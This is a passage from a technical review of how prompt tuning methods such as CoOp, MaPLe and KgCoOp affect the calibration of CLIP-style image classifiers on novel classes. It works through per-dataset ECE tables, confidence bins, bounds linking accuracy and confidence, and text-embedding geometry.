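| Flowers102 | 4.91 | 18.34 | 11.49 | 13.43 | 5.99 | +18 |
| SUN397 | 3.48 | 13.70 | 2.20 | 3.01 | 1.28 | +14 |
| EuroSAT | 9.12 | 12.71 | 12.32 | 9.06 | 6.82 | +10 |
| StanfordCars | 3.31 | 12.50 | 2.31 | 2.02 | 2.81 | +12 |
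| ImageNet | 2.09 | 10.69 | 1.65 | 2.39 | 1.80 | +11 |
| Caltech101 | 1.60 | 4.08 | 3.89 | 1.33 | 1.96 | +4 |
| Food101 | 1.83 | 3.83 | 1.70 | 1.26 | 1.98 | +4 |
| OxfordPets | 3.42 | 1.83 | 2.19 | 2.51 | 3.16 | +1 |

On nine of the 11 datasets, CoOp's signed gap is within a point of its ECE. Underconfident bins add to ECE but reduce the signed gap, so nearly all of the error on these datasets is overconfidence. On EuroSAT, the ECE is about three points larger than the signed gap, so underconfident bins account for roughly 1.5 points of the error.

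OxfordPets is the only dataset on which CoOp's ECE is lower than zero-shot CLIP's. Zero-shot CLIP is slightly underconfident on the novel breeds, with an accuracy of 97% and an average confidence of 94%. CoOp is better calibrated because its accuracy drops to 91%, close to its average confidence of 92%.

The table's zero-shot ECE on DTD, 6.86, is probably too low. Zero-shot CLIP has an average confidence of 0.52 and an accuracy of 60.6% on this dataset, a difference of at least eight points even after allowing for rounding. ECE cannot be smaller than this difference. The adaptive calibration error (ACE) of 8.93 is consistent with the confidence and accuracy figures. CoOp's increase in ECE on DTD is therefore probably closer to 18 points than to 20.

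### What the datasets with large errors have in common

CoOp's calibration error (ECE) is smallest on Caltech101, Food101 and OxfordPets, the three datasets on which zero-shot CLIP classifies more than 90% of novel-class images correctly. It is largest on FGVCAircraft and DTD, where zero-shot CLIP is least accurate. Across all 11 datasets, the rank correlation between zero-shot CLIP's error rate on the novel classes and CoOp's ECE is 0.70.

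This relationship is partly arithmetic, because confidence cannot exceed 100% and so overconfidence cannot exceed the share of wrong predictions. CoOp misclassifies about 9% of the novel-class images in OxfordPets, so its average overconfidence there cannot exceed about nine points. On FGVCAircraft it misclassifies 77%, so the limit there is 77 points.

On both Caltech101 and DTD, CoOp makes about twice as many mistakes on novel classes as its confidence implies. On Caltech101 it gets nine of every 100 novel-class images wrong, while its average confidence of 0.95 implies five mistakes. On DTD it gets 56 wrong, while its confidence implies 29. Although the ratio is similar, the ECE is more than six times as large on DTD. A serious underestimate of how often the model is wrong can therefore occur even when the ECE is small, as on an easy dataset.

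The size of the tuning set does not explain the differences. OxfordPets has 304 tuning images from 19 base classes, DTD has 384 from 24, and both have about 20 novel classes. Yet CoOp has its smallest error on OxfordPets and its second largest on DTD. EuroSAT has 80 tuning images and ImageNet has 8,000, but CoOp's errors on them are 12.71 and 10.69.

The class names may also matter. FGVCAircraft labels aircraft by variant, such as "737-800", and DTD's classes are adjectives such as "banded". Web captions probably describe images with these words less often than with the names of dishes or dog breeds. If the text encoder only weakly associates a name with the appearance of its class, the learned vectors in front of the name could have more influence on the text embedding. This is conjecture, and the per-dataset results only partly support it.

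### Datasets that are hard for CoOp and datasets that are hard for most methods

CoOp has an ECE of 19.24 on UCF101, its third-worst dataset, but CoCoOp, MaPLe and KgCoOp all have ECEs below 5 there, lower than zero-shot CLIP's. These three methods are also better calibrated than zero-shot CLIP on SUN397 and StanfordCars, where CoOp's ECEs are 13.70 and 12.50. The overconfidence on these datasets therefore depends on how CoOp tunes the prompt and is not inevitable when tuning on half of the classes.

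On DTD, FGVCAircraft and Flowers102, by contrast, CoCoOp and MaPLe are also much worse calibrated than zero-shot CLIP. MaPLe's higher average error comes entirely from these three datasets. It is better calibrated than zero-shot CLIP on seven of the other eight, and worse by 0.3 points on ImageNet.

CoCoOp and MaPLe have the same calibration error on DTD, 15.71, which could be a copying mistake. Their adaptive calibration errors are 15.73 and 15.38, so any mistake would probably be small and in MaPLe's value. Sharifdeen and colleagues report different values for both methods, including, on DTD, an adaptive error of 14.90 for MaPLe and an ECE of 11.26 for CoCoOp. In both papers, CoCoOp and MaPLe have their four largest errors on DTD, Flowers102, FGVCAircraft and EuroSAT.

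Individual cells are less certain than this overall pattern. Sharifdeen and colleagues report that the ECE of CoCoOp on Flowers102 had a variance of 8.82 over three seeds, a standard deviation of about three points. The two papers report ECEs of 11.49 and 9.17 for this cell, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Methods that keep the tuned prompt close to zero-shot CLIP have the most trouble with FGVCAircraft. Wang and colleagues report errors of 12.53 for KgCoOp, 13.18 for ProGrad and 9.79 for PromptSRC, compared with 6.55 for zero-shot CLIP. Without this dataset, KgCoOp's average would be 3.55 and zero-shot CLIP's 4.21, a clear advantage for KgCoOp instead of a tie. The second group also reports high errors for PromptSRC (12.92) and, to a lesser extent, ProGrad (9.21). But it lists an adaptive error of only 5.86 for KgCoOp, so KgCoOp's weakness on aircraft may be specific to the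 2024 runs.

FLYP, which updates all of CLIP's weights, also has its largest error on FGVCAircraft, 36.52. Its error on DTD is 12.30, less than half of CoOp's, but its errors on SUN397 and StanfordCars are 21.72 and 19.90, well above CoOp's. This suggests that unusual class names are not the whole explanation, since DTD would then be among the worst datasets for FLYP too. For methods that adapt only the image side, Wang, Li and Wei found the largest errors on DTD, 13.04 for visual prompt tuning and 7.45 for CLIP-Adapter, but they tested only four datasets, which did not include FGVCAircraft.

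### Base classes on each dataset

The same appendix tables show whether the models are overconfident or underconfident on base classes, which average ECE does not. The table below compares CoOp with KgCoOp, its anchored counterpart.

| Dataset | CoOp, ECE | CoOp, confidence minus accuracy | KgCoOp, ECE | KgCoOp, confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGVCAircraft | 5.56 | +5 | 5.88 | −6 |
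| DTD | 6.47 | +6 | 7.97 | −8 |
| UCF101 | 3.64 | +4 | 4.17 | −4 |
| Flowers102 | 2.26 | −2 | 9.97 | −10 |
| SUN397 | 4.42 | +4 | 4.68 | −5 |
| EuroSAT | 1.33 | −2 | 10.84 | −11 |
| StanfordCars | 2.76 | −3 | 11.36 | −11 |
| ImageNet | 1.65 | +1 | 2.63 | −3 |
| Caltech101 | 0.75 | 0 | 2.32 | −2 |
| Food101 | 2.64 | +2 | 1.35 | −2 |
| OxfordPets | 0.97 | −1 | 2.96 | −3 |

On base classes, KgCoOp is underconfident on every dataset, most of all on StanfordCars, EuroSAT and Flowers102, while CoOp is overconfident on six datasets and slightly underconfident on four. CoOp's overconfidence on these classes is largest on DTD and FGVCAircraft, which also have the largest novel-class errors. On these two datasets, a small part of the overconfidence therefore does not depend on whether a class was used in tuning. A prompt that fits 16 images per class too closely would be overconfident on any new image.

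These figures show that CoOp is overconfident by about four points on the base classes of UCF101. The temperature-scaling experiment above had suggested that it was underconfident on them, because a temperature fitted on base classes increased its novel-class calibration error. That temperature also raised the base-class calibration error, from 3.64 to 5.83, so the 204 held-out images used for fitting must have been unrepresentative of the test images. The same happened on Food101, where the base-class calibration error rose from 2.64 to 4.81.

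### Where on the confidence scale the gap lies

CoOp's average gap of 27 points on DTD could come from similar overconfidence at every confidence level, or from large gaps at a few levels. Wang and colleagues published the signed gap, in percentage points, for each of ten confidence bins on the novel classes of DTD. The labels seem to mark the upper edge of each bin, so "0.9" covers confidences from 0.8 to 0.9.

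| Bin | CoOp | MaPLe | ProGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +19.2 | 0.0 | −3.8 |
| 0.3 | +18.9 | −12.8 | +0.1 |
| 0.4 | +15.9 | +3.9 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | +20.4 | +16.7 | +4.3 |
| 0.6 | +33.3 | +10.5 | +6.3 |
| 0.7 | +30.3 | +38.1 | +3.5 |
| 0.8 | +37.8 | +23.9 | +8.1 |
| 0.9 | +41.6 | +19.1 | +1.2 |
| 1.0 | +18.6 | +12.1 | +4.9 |

CoOp is overconfident in all nine bins. The gap is largest, at 41.6 points, for predictions with 80% to 90% confidence, of which only 38% to 48% are correct. Even in the top bin, where confidence is above 90%, accuracy is between 71% and 81%. If a person reviewed only the predictions with confidence below 80%, they would miss many mistakes.

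ProGrad's gap is never larger than 8.1 points, and in the top two bins MaPLe's gaps are smaller than CoOp's.

The gap is smaller in the top bin partly because confidence cannot go above 1. If tuning doubles the difference between the logits of a two-class model without changing its predictions, a probability of 0.60 becomes 0.69, 0.75 becomes 0.90 and 0.99 becomes 0.9999. If the original probabilities were right, the model is now overconfident by 9, 15 and 1 points. The gap in this example is largest at a reported confidence just below 0.9, as it is for CoOp on DTD. CoOp's gaps are much larger than those in the example, and its accuracy also changes, so larger logit differences alone may not explain all of its overconfidence.

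The bin table does not list how many images each bin contains. Confidence in the 0.2 bin is at most 20%, so a gap of 19.2 points means that practically every prediction was wrong, which would be unsurprising if the bin held only a few images. The maximum calibration error gives a rough idea of how the error is spread across bins. Sharifdeen and colleagues report a value of 7.06 for CoOp on the novel classes of DTD, far below the gap of 41.6 in the 0.9 bin. This fits the earlier suspicion that papers in this area weight each bin's gap by its share of the images before taking the maximum. If so, no bin contributes more than about seven of DTD's 27 points, so the error comes from at least four bins. DTD is one of the two datasets on which CoOp does worst, so other datasets would probably have smaller gaps in most bins.

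### Number of shots

The results so far come from tuning with 16 images per base class. Wang and colleagues also varied the number of shots and found calibration errors across the settings they tried. Accuracy, they note by contrast, tends to rise with more shots. They present the results on shots in a chart with an exponential vertical axis and no accompanying numbers, so these results are better evidence that the problem persists than of how fast it grows or shrinks.

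Additional shots are unlikely to remove the novel-class error, because all the extra images show base classes and the cross-entropy loss never compares an image with a novel class name. More images per class should make it harder for the prompt to overfit to individual photographs, which could reduce overconfidence on base classes. But they don't show whether the model's confidence on a novel class such as "wind farm" is justified. More shots could also increase the novel-class error, because they can mean more training steps and so move the prompt further from its starting point.

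Comparing datasets with different numbers of tuning images cannot replace an experiment that varies the number of shots. At 16 shots per class, ImageNet has a hundred times as many tuning images as EuroSAT, but it also has a hundred times as many classes, and the two differ in nearly every other respect.

### Image encoders and models other than CLIP

Most of the published results use ViT-B/16, which divides an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Wang and colleagues also measured novel-class ECE on Flowers102 with two other CLIP encoders, ViT-B/32, which uses larger patches, and ResNet-50, a convolutional network. OpenAI trained each image encoder together with its own text encoder, so changing one also changes the other.

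| Encoder | CoOp | CoCoOp | ProGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 15.72 | 6.00 | 4.10 |
| ViT-B/32 | 21.07 | 9.71 | 5.11 |
| ViT-B/16 | 18.34 | 11.49 | 5.45 |

CoOp's error is large with all three encoders, not only ViT-B/16. With each encoder, CoOp has the highest error and ProGrad the lowest. For CoCoOp and ProGrad, error is lowest with ResNet-50 and highest with ViT-B/16, while CoOp's is highest with ViT-B/32. The differences between the two ViT encoders could be chance, since there is only one dataset and the standard deviation between CoCoOp runs is about three points. The table has no zero-shot results for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, so it is unclear how much of the error with those encoders was present before tuning.

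SigLIP is a more distant comparison because it was trained to judge each image-caption pair separately instead of picking the right caption from a batch. In the results of Ahamed and colleagues given earlier, CoOp roughly doubles the novel-class error with SigLIP and nearly triples it with CLIP. This difference in training objective may explain the smaller increase, but SigLIP also differs from CLIP in its training data and in how it scales similarities, so comparing the two models cannot separate these factors.

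Sharifdeen and colleagues tuned prompts for two pathology models, PLIP and QuiltNet, on three tissue-image datasets. With the ordinary cross-entropy loss, ECE on Kather was 5.92 for PLIP and 2.49 for QuiltNet. On PanNuke it was 17.82 and 19.70, and on DigestPath 9.50 and 11.27. As with the everyday images, ECE varies more with the dataset than with the model, and PanNuke also has the lowest accuracy. These results do not separate base classes from novel ones, and ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. They are therefore evidence that prompt tuning can leave medical classifiers badly calibrated, but not that it makes them overconfident on unseen classes.

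### Familiar classes in unfamiliar images

Prompt tuning can also affect calibration when the classes stay the same but the images look different from those used in tuning. Wang, Li and Wei tuned CoOp on all 1,000 ImageNet classes with 16 shots and tested it on four variants of the dataset: ImageNetV2 (newly collected photographs), ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A (photographs that mislead classifiers) and ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and other renditions). CoOp's ECE averaged 7.18 over the four, compared with 4.79 for zero-shot CLIP. This increase of 2.4 points is smaller than the 8.6 points in the base-to-novel test on ImageNet, so new classes hurt calibration more than new kinds of images did. CoOp's ECE was higher than zero-shot CLIP's on ImageNet-A (15.34 against 8.34) but lower on ImageNet-R (0.80 against 3.51). MaPLe's average was 5.23, close to zero-shot CLIP's. Sharifdeen and colleagues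 tested MaPLe on the same variants and reported base and novel classes separately, but on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R the accuracies and ECEs for the two groups are identical to two decimals. They probably evaluated the same images twice, so we cannot tell from their figures whether the effects of new images and new classes add up.

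## The calibration gap compared with the accuracy gap

A model can become more overconfident on novel classes because its accuracy falls, its confidence rises, or both. In the averages that Wang, Li and Wei published, CoOp's accuracy on novel classes is 12.6 points below that of zero-shot CLIP, while its average confidence can be at most 6.6 points higher. Most of CoOp's overconfidence in that comparison therefore comes from lost accuracy. Rescaling the logits cannot recover that accuracy, because it does not change the predicted class.

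### How ECE limits average confidence

Papers on prompt tuning rarely publish average confidence, but accuracy and ECE limit it to a range. The argument about FGVCAircraft's base classes above relied on this limit. A bin's accuracy and confidence are plain averages over its predictions, as *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) sets out, so weighting each bin by its share of the $N$ predictions and adding up the bins gives the averages over the whole test set. If $\bar{c}$ is the average confidence and $a$ the accuracy, then

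$$\bar{c} - a = \sum_{g=1}^{G}\frac{|b_g|}{N}\bigl(\text{conf}(b_g) - \text{acc}(b_g)\bigr)$$

The difference between average confidence $\bar{c}$ and accuracy $a$ is the weighted sum of the per-bin gaps between confidence and accuracy. ECE sums the absolute values of the same weighted gaps, so $|\bar{c} - a| \le \text{ECE}$, with equality when all the gaps have the same sign. If the ECE combines overconfident and underconfident bins, as *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) warns it can, average confidence lies strictly between $a - \text{ECE}$ and $a + \text{ECE}$.

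The limit holds for any number of bins, because ECE equals $|\bar{c} - a|$ with a single bin, and splitting a bin never lowers ECE. The limit also holds for averages over several datasets, because it holds on each one.

To compare a tuned model (subscript $t$) with zero-shot CLIP (subscript 0), we can split the change in overconfidence into two parts:

$$(\bar{c}_t - a_t) - (\bar{c}_0 - a_0) = (\bar{c}_t - \bar{c}_0) + (a_0 - a_t)$$

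The first term on the right is added confidence and the second is lost accuracy.

### Lost accuracy and added confidence in CoOp

The table applies the limit to three sets of published novel-class averages. The last two columns are calculated from those averages and do not appear in the papers.

| Source and model | Zero-shot accuracy / ECE | CoOp accuracy / ECE | Lost accuracy | Added confidence, at most |
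|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Li and Wei, CLIP | 74.32 / 4.61 | 61.74 / 14.58 | 12.6 | 6.6 |
| Sharifdeen and colleagues, CLIP | 74.30 / 4.43 | 68.32 / 12.45 | 6.0 | 10.9 |
| Ahamed and colleagues, SigLIP | 81.67 / 3.22 | 76.16 / 6.94 | 5.5 | 4.7 |

In the first row, CoOp's average confidence is at most 61.74 + 14.58 = 76.3%, and zero-shot CLIP's is at least 74.32 − 4.61 = 69.7%. Tuning therefore raised average confidence by at most 6.6 points, so lost accuracy accounts for at least 65% of the increase in overconfidence. In the second row, the same calculation gives at least 35%, so either lost accuracy or higher confidence could account for more of the increase.

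The two CLIP rows differ mainly because CoOp's accuracy is 6.6 points higher in the results of Sharifdeen and colleagues, while its ECE is only 2.1 points lower. So CoOp's accuracy on novel classes depends more on the details of the tuning runs than its ECE does, and the split also depends on those details.

The last column assumes that CoOp is overconfident in every bin and zero-shot CLIP underconfident in every bin. The first assumption is nearly right. In the per-dataset results of Wang and colleagues above, CoOp's confidence exceeds its accuracy by about 13.5 points on average, close to its ECE of 13.84. The second is too extreme, since zero-shot CLIP stays close to the diagonal in the published reliability diagrams. If zero-shot CLIP's average confidence equalled its accuracy, CoOp would be more confident than zero-shot CLIP by about 2 points in the first row and 6.5 in the second. In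 the first row, CoOp's confidence on novel classes would then roughly match zero-shot CLIP's accuracy, but CoOp's own accuracy is lower.

For two datasets, the 2024 results include average confidence for both models, so the change in the calibration gap can be split exactly into changes in accuracy and confidence. On DTD, tuning lowered accuracy by 17 points and raised confidence by 19, so the model went from underconfident by 9 points to overconfident by 27. On OxfordPets, accuracy fell by 6 points and confidence by 2.

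Wang, Li and Wei list an ECE of 8.89 for zero-shot CLIP on DTD, which confirms that the 2024 paper's 6.86 is too low. The two papers' zero-shot results for novel classes differ only on DTD, so that dataset explains the whole difference between their averages of 4.43 and 4.61. Sharifdeen and colleagues kept the lower DTD value. With 8.89, the maximum added confidence in the second row of the table is 11.1 points.

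Added confidence can also account for the larger part of the calibration gap. Wang, Li and Wei tuned prompts on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, using five tissue types as base classes. Two of the four novel types are associated with colorectal cancer.

| Method | Novel accuracy | Novel ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 44.71 | 15.27 |
| CoOp | 31.58 | 61.28 |
| DEPT | 30.06 | 62.18 |
| MaPLe | 35.46 | 13.47 |
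| KgCoOp | 40.80 | 12.45 |

CoOp lost 13 points of accuracy, but its ECE rose by 46. Underconfidence can account for at most 31.6 points of CoOp's ECE, because a bin cannot be underconfident by more than its accuracy. If CoOp was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was 93%, while zero-shot CLIP's was at most 60%. In that case, tuning added at least 33 points of confidence, more than twice the accuracy lost. MaPLe lost nine points of accuracy on the same images, and its ECE fell slightly. These results come from a single dataset that is hard for CLIP, whose accuracy on the base types is 24.64% before tuning.

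### Explanations that assume unchanged accuracy

Wang, Li and Wei attribute the overconfidence to the cross-entropy loss, which they say raises confidence on both base and novel classes. The increase suits the base classes, where accuracy improves, but not the novel classes, where they describe accuracy as "nearly unchanged". Their evidence includes a chart for the action dataset UCF101, on which the tuned models have higher average confidence than zero-shot CLIP for both base and novel classes.

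The paper's accuracy table supports the description for only some methods. Zero-shot CLIP averages 74.32% on novel classes. MaPLe (73.89%) and CoPrompt (73.29%) are within about a point of that, and CoCoOp (72.47%) is roughly two points below. These three methods' ECEs are only 0.9 to 1.5 points above zero-shot CLIP's, so even their small losses of accuracy could account for half or more of the increase. But DEPT (65.04%) and CoOp (61.74%) are about 9 and 13 points below zero-shot CLIP in accuracy. The paper notes elsewhere that most prompt-tuning methods are less accurate than zero-shot CLIP on novel classes.

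CoOp's accuracy also changes on UCF101. In the results of Sharifdeen and colleagues, it is 15.8 points below zero-shot CLIP's, and CoOp's average confidence is at most 8.5 points higher.

The limits also show that CoOp's confidence rose more on base classes than on novel ones. On base classes, zero-shot CLIP has an accuracy of 69.49% and an ECE of 3.58, and CoOp has 82.97% and 3.07. Zero-shot CLIP's average confidence is therefore at most 73.1% and CoOp's at least 79.9%, an increase of at least 6.8 points. On novel classes, the increase is at most 6.6 points. A larger increase on base classes is desirable, but it was not large enough to match a difference of 21 points in accuracy.

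By the same calculation, KgCoOp is more confident on base classes than zero-shot CLIP, although Wang, Li and Wei describe it as keeping zero-shot CLIP's confidence level. KgCoOp has a base-class accuracy of 82.29% and an ECE of 5.82, so its average confidence is at least 76.5%, which is at least 3.4 points above zero-shot CLIP's. Its confidence rises less than its accuracy, which rises by 12.8 points.

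Two papers misstate the direction of the accuracy change. Sharifdeen and colleagues write that CoOp and MaPLe are more accurate than zero-shot CLIP on novel classes. In their table, CoOp is six points worse. MaPLe is 0.9 points better, but without its large gain on EuroSAT, its average would be slightly below zero-shot CLIP's.

Ahamed and colleagues also write, incorrectly, that prompt tuning improves zero-shot accuracy. On CLIP, only four of their nine methods improve accuracy on novel classes (MaPLe, PromptSRC, HiCroPL and MMRL), and the nine-method average is 74.09%, compared with 74.92% for zero-shot CLIP. On SigLIP, only three of the nine improve it. Such misstatements make the calibration error look like a side effect of better classification. With CoOp, both classification and calibration get worse on novel classes.

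### Datasets on which accuracy and calibration diverge

The table covers four of the models that Sharifdeen and colleagues tested. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE, on novel classes.

| Dataset | Zero-shot CLIP | CoOp | MaPLe | KgCoOp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 72.40\* / 2.09 | 59.07 / 10.69 | 70.50 / 1.93 | 69.70 / 1.84 |
| Caltech101 | 94.10 / 1.55 | 94.18 / 2.16 | 95.10 / 1.62 | 94.43 / 1.71 |
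| OxfordPets | 97.10 / 3.42 | 96.49 / 1.67 | 97.85 / 2.63 | 97.67 / 3.42 |
| StanfordCars | 75.00 / 3.31 | 65.29 / 11.73 | 73.57 / 3.09 | 74.25 / 3.36 |
| Flowers102 | 77.50 / 4.91 | 69.90 / 12.13 | 72.80 / 11.67 | 75.10 / 5.03 |
| Food101 | 91.10 / 1.83 | 90.57 / 3.03 | 92.10 / 1.19 | 91.65 / 2.04 |
| FGVCAircraft | 35.90 / 6.55 | 24.79 / 30.44 | 34.53 / 11.24 | 36.77\* / 6.06 |
| SUN397 | 75.50 / 3.48 | 70.77 / 13.70 | 78.20 / 2.21 | 76.33 / 1.66 |
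| DTD | 60.60 / 6.86\* | 52.98 / 20.82 | 58.47 / 12.16 | 54.23 / 4.38 |
| EuroSAT | 63.80 / 9.12 | 64.68\* / 11.88 | 75.90 / 11.68 | 64.68\* / 8.67 |
| UCF101 | 78.60 / 5.52 | 62.83 / 18.74 | 77.85 / 3.98 | 75.59 / 2.65 |

The asterisks mark doubtful values. The ImageNet accuracy of 72.40 for zero-shot CLIP also appears in the base-class table, and the printed average of 74.30 is correct only if the novel-class value is about 68.1. KgCoOp's accuracy on FGVCAircraft is the same as its base-class accuracy on that dataset. CoOp and KgCoOp have the same accuracy on EuroSAT, so one value may be a copy of the other. The DTD value is the ECE discussed above.

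CoOp's calibration usually worsens more on datasets where the model loses more accuracy. Calibration barely changes on Caltech101, Food101 and OxfordPets, where CoOp loses less than a point of accuracy, and gets much worse on UCF101 and FGVCAircraft, where CoOp loses the most. With the corrected values for ImageNet and DTD, the rank correlation between the loss of accuracy and the increase in ECE is 0.80 over the 11 datasets.

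On FGVCAircraft and SUN397, the loss of accuracy is too small to explain the rise in calibration error. CoOp loses 11.1 points of accuracy on FGVCAircraft, but its ECE rises by 23.9. If CoOp is overconfident in every bin, as the 2024 signed gaps suggest, its confidence rose by at least 12.8 points. Under the same assumption, its confidence on SUN397 rose by at least 5.5 points, while accuracy fell by 4.7.

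On Caltech101, CoOp's accuracy is unchanged and its ECE is 0.6 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance with 916 test images. MaPLe's result on EuroSAT is a clearer exception. MaPLe gains 12.1 points of accuracy over zero-shot CLIP, but its ECE is 11.68, compared with 9.12. The higher ECE need not mean overconfidence, because MaPLe would be underconfident if it classified satellite images better without becoming more confident. The published figures don't show whether this happened, since they only narrow MaPLe's average confidence to between 64.2% and 87.6%, and zero-shot CLIP's to between 54.7% and 72.9%.

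On the novel classes of DTD and UCF101, KgCoOp is less accurate than zero-shot CLIP but has a lower ECE. On DTD, it loses 6.4 points of accuracy. Zero-shot CLIP is underconfident there, so a model that kept the same confidence and lost some accuracy would be better calibrated. On UCF101, KgCoOp loses three points of accuracy and its ECE falls by 2.9.

The averages of Wang, Li and Wei also include methods that are close in accuracy or in ECE but not in both. KgCoOp and CoCoOp have nearly the same accuracy on novel classes, 72.21% and 72.47%, but ECEs of 4.48 and 6.14. CoOp and DEPT have the same ECE, 14.58, but DEPT's accuracy is 3.3 points higher. PromptKD is 5.5 points more accurate than zero-shot CLIP and has about the same ECE, 4.38.

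### Acting only on confident predictions

Accuracy and calibration affect a user differently when the user accepts predictions above a confidence threshold and sends the remaining images to a person. For example, suppose four hypothetical models each classify 1,000 novel images with a confidence of either 0.9 or 0.5, and the user accepts predictions with a confidence above 0.8.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Sent to a person |
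|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 70% | 70% | 0 | 500 | 50 | 500 |
| Less accurate, with confidence lowered to match | 60% | 60% | 0 | 250 | 25 | 750 |
| Less accurate, with the same confidence | 60% | 70% | 10 | 500 | 100 | 500 |
| More confident, with the same accuracy | 70% | 80% | 10 | 750 | 175 | 250 |

The second model is less accurate than the first, but the threshold still works, because 10% of the accepted predictions are wrong, as a confidence of 0.9 implies. The lower accuracy means that a person has to check 250 more images. The third model's accuracy has fallen but its confidence has not, and 20% of its accepted predictions are wrong. The fourth model is as accurate as the first, but it accepts 250 more images and classifies only half of those extra images correctly, so the number of unnoticed mistakes rises from 50 to 175.

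The third and fourth models have the same ECE and signed gap, but the fourth makes more unnoticed mistakes. CoOp's average results in the 2025 figures are closer to the third model, while its results on PathMNIST are closer to the fourth and also show a large loss of accuracy. Ahamed and colleagues similarly write that overconfidence leads to inappropriate automation and missed human review, while underconfidence wastes experts' time.

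A confidence threshold is only useful if correct predictions tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, and ECE does not measure this. A model that gives every prediction a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero, but any threshold would either accept all its predictions or reject them all. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) points out that when accuracy is high, a model with uniformly high confidence can have a deceptively low ECE. CoOp's small calibration errors on Caltech101 and OxfordPets therefore don't show that its few mistakes there have low confidence.

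The average confidence alone leaves a wide range of possibilities. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) splits it into the average confidence of the wrong predictions and that of the correct ones, each weighted by its share of the total:

$$\bar{c} = (1 - a)\,\bar{c}_{\text{wrong}} + a\,\bar{c}_{\text{correct}}$$

If CoOp's 2025 averages came from a single test, an accuracy of 61.74%, an average confidence of 76.3% and an ECE of 14.58 would be consistent with two extremes. In one, every prediction has a confidence of 0.763, so a confidence threshold can't separate correct predictions from wrong ones. In the other, correct predictions have a confidence of 1 and wrong ones 0.38, so any threshold between those values separates them perfectly.

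The usual measure of this separation is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Wang, Li and Wei evaluate calibration with four metrics, all of which compare confidence with accuracy. Sharifdeen and colleagues plot the wrong predictions on novel classes by confidence and find many of them in the high-confidence bins after ordinary cross-entropy tuning. But judging a threshold also requires knowing how many correct predictions fall in those bins.

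If a tuned model ranks its predictions well by confidence, a user can compensate for overconfidence by raising the confidence threshold. Choosing the new threshold reliably would require labelled images of the novel classes, which are unavailable during tuning in the base-to-novel setting.

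## What the text embeddings show after tuning

CoOp leaves the image vectors unchanged, so any change in its confidence must come from the text embeddings. After tuning, the embeddings of novel class names lie far from those of base names. On the dataset where researchers measured the spread within each group, both groups are more spread out than in zero-shot CLIP. Two 2026 papers instead describe the base classes as squeezed together. The conflict is probably smaller than it looks, because they mostly compare datasets with each other rather than tuned embeddings with the original ones.

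### Distance from novel names to base names

Wang and colleagues passed images and matching class texts from DTD through zero-shot CLIP and CLIP tuned with CoOp. They plotted the resulting vectors in two dimensions with singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most. Images and texts lie in separate regions, a known property of CLIP called the modality gap. In zero-shot CLIP, the texts form one fairly compact group. After tuning, the base names and the novel names form two clearly separated groups.

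This kind of projection can make vectors look closer together than they are, but not farther apart, so the gap after tuning is real. The zero-shot plot is weaker evidence that there was no gap before tuning, because one could have existed in the other 510 dimensions.

To measure the gap for individual classes, the team used a score called proximity. For a novel class with text embedding $\mathbf{w}_i$, they find the five nearest base-class embeddings, average the distances to them and apply a decreasing exponential:

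$$P(\mathbf{w}_i, \mathcal{W}) = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{5}\sum_{\mathbf{w}_j \in \mathcal{N}_5(\mathbf{w}_i, \mathcal{W})}\lVert \mathbf{w}_i - \mathbf{w}_j\rVert_2\Bigr)$$

Here $\mathcal{W}$ is the set of base-class embeddings, $\mathcal{N}_5$ gives the five nearest, and all embeddings have length 1. A novel name has a proximity of 0.64 if its cosine similarity with each of its five neighbours is 0.9, and 0.46 if the similarity is 0.7.

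In per-class plots for StanfordCars, novel classes with lower proximity had higher confidence and were more overconfident, as measured by signed calibration error. The paper draws the same conclusion from similar plots in its appendix, which cover eight datasets and five methods (CoOp, CoCoOp, KgCoOp, ProGrad and MaPLe).

Individual points in these plots are noisy. StanfordCars has only about 41 test images per novel class, so at 65% accuracy, one class's measured accuracy has a standard error of about seven percentage points. The team also grouped the images by predicted class, not by true class. A class therefore looks overconfident if the model assigns many images of other cars to it, even if the model classifies images of that class well.

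A name with low proximity may already have been far from the base names before tuning, so low proximity alone does not show that tuning moved it. Wang and colleagues also divided each name's proximity after tuning by its proximity before tuning, a ratio that their correction method, DAC, uses. Classes with a lower ratio also had higher confidence, so confidence is related to the change in position as well as to the position itself.

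However, proximity can only be an indirect cause of overconfidence in this test, because the softmax for a novel image includes only the novel names. If tuning moved all 98 base names of StanfordCars and left the novel names in place, every novel name's proximity would change, but confidence on novel images would not. That confidence depends on how the novel names lie relative to each other and to the image. The two separate groups in the DTD plot would matter directly only if the evaluation used a joint list of base and novel names.

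Wang and colleagues suggest that a class name far from those used in tuning may no longer be well aligned with its images. This is plausible and would explain lost accuracy as well as misplaced confidence. But the plots do not test it, because proximity measures distances between texts, not between texts and images.

### Spacing among the names on one list

Wang, Li and Wei measured the spacing within each group of names. Their feature divergence score averages the distance from each embedding $\mathbf{z}_i$ to its $M$ nearest neighbours in the same set, and then averages the result over all $N$ embeddings:

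$$\text{FD}(\mathcal{Z}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{M}\sum_{\mathbf{z}_j \in \mathcal{N}_M(\mathbf{z}_i)}\text{dist}(\mathbf{z}_i, \mathbf{z}_j)$$

A higher score means that names are farther from the names closest to them. Cosine similarity is given as an example of "dist" in the definition, but similarity falls as vectors spread out, so the scores presumably use a distance such as one minus the cosine.

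On UCF101, CoOp's score was much higher than zero-shot CLIP's for both base and novel names. CoCoOp, MaPLe, PromptSRC and CoPrompt also raised the score for both groups. The increase for novel names is more informative because the tuning objective doesn't refer to them. KgCoOp's score stayed close to zero-shot CLIP's when its anchoring penalty was strong.

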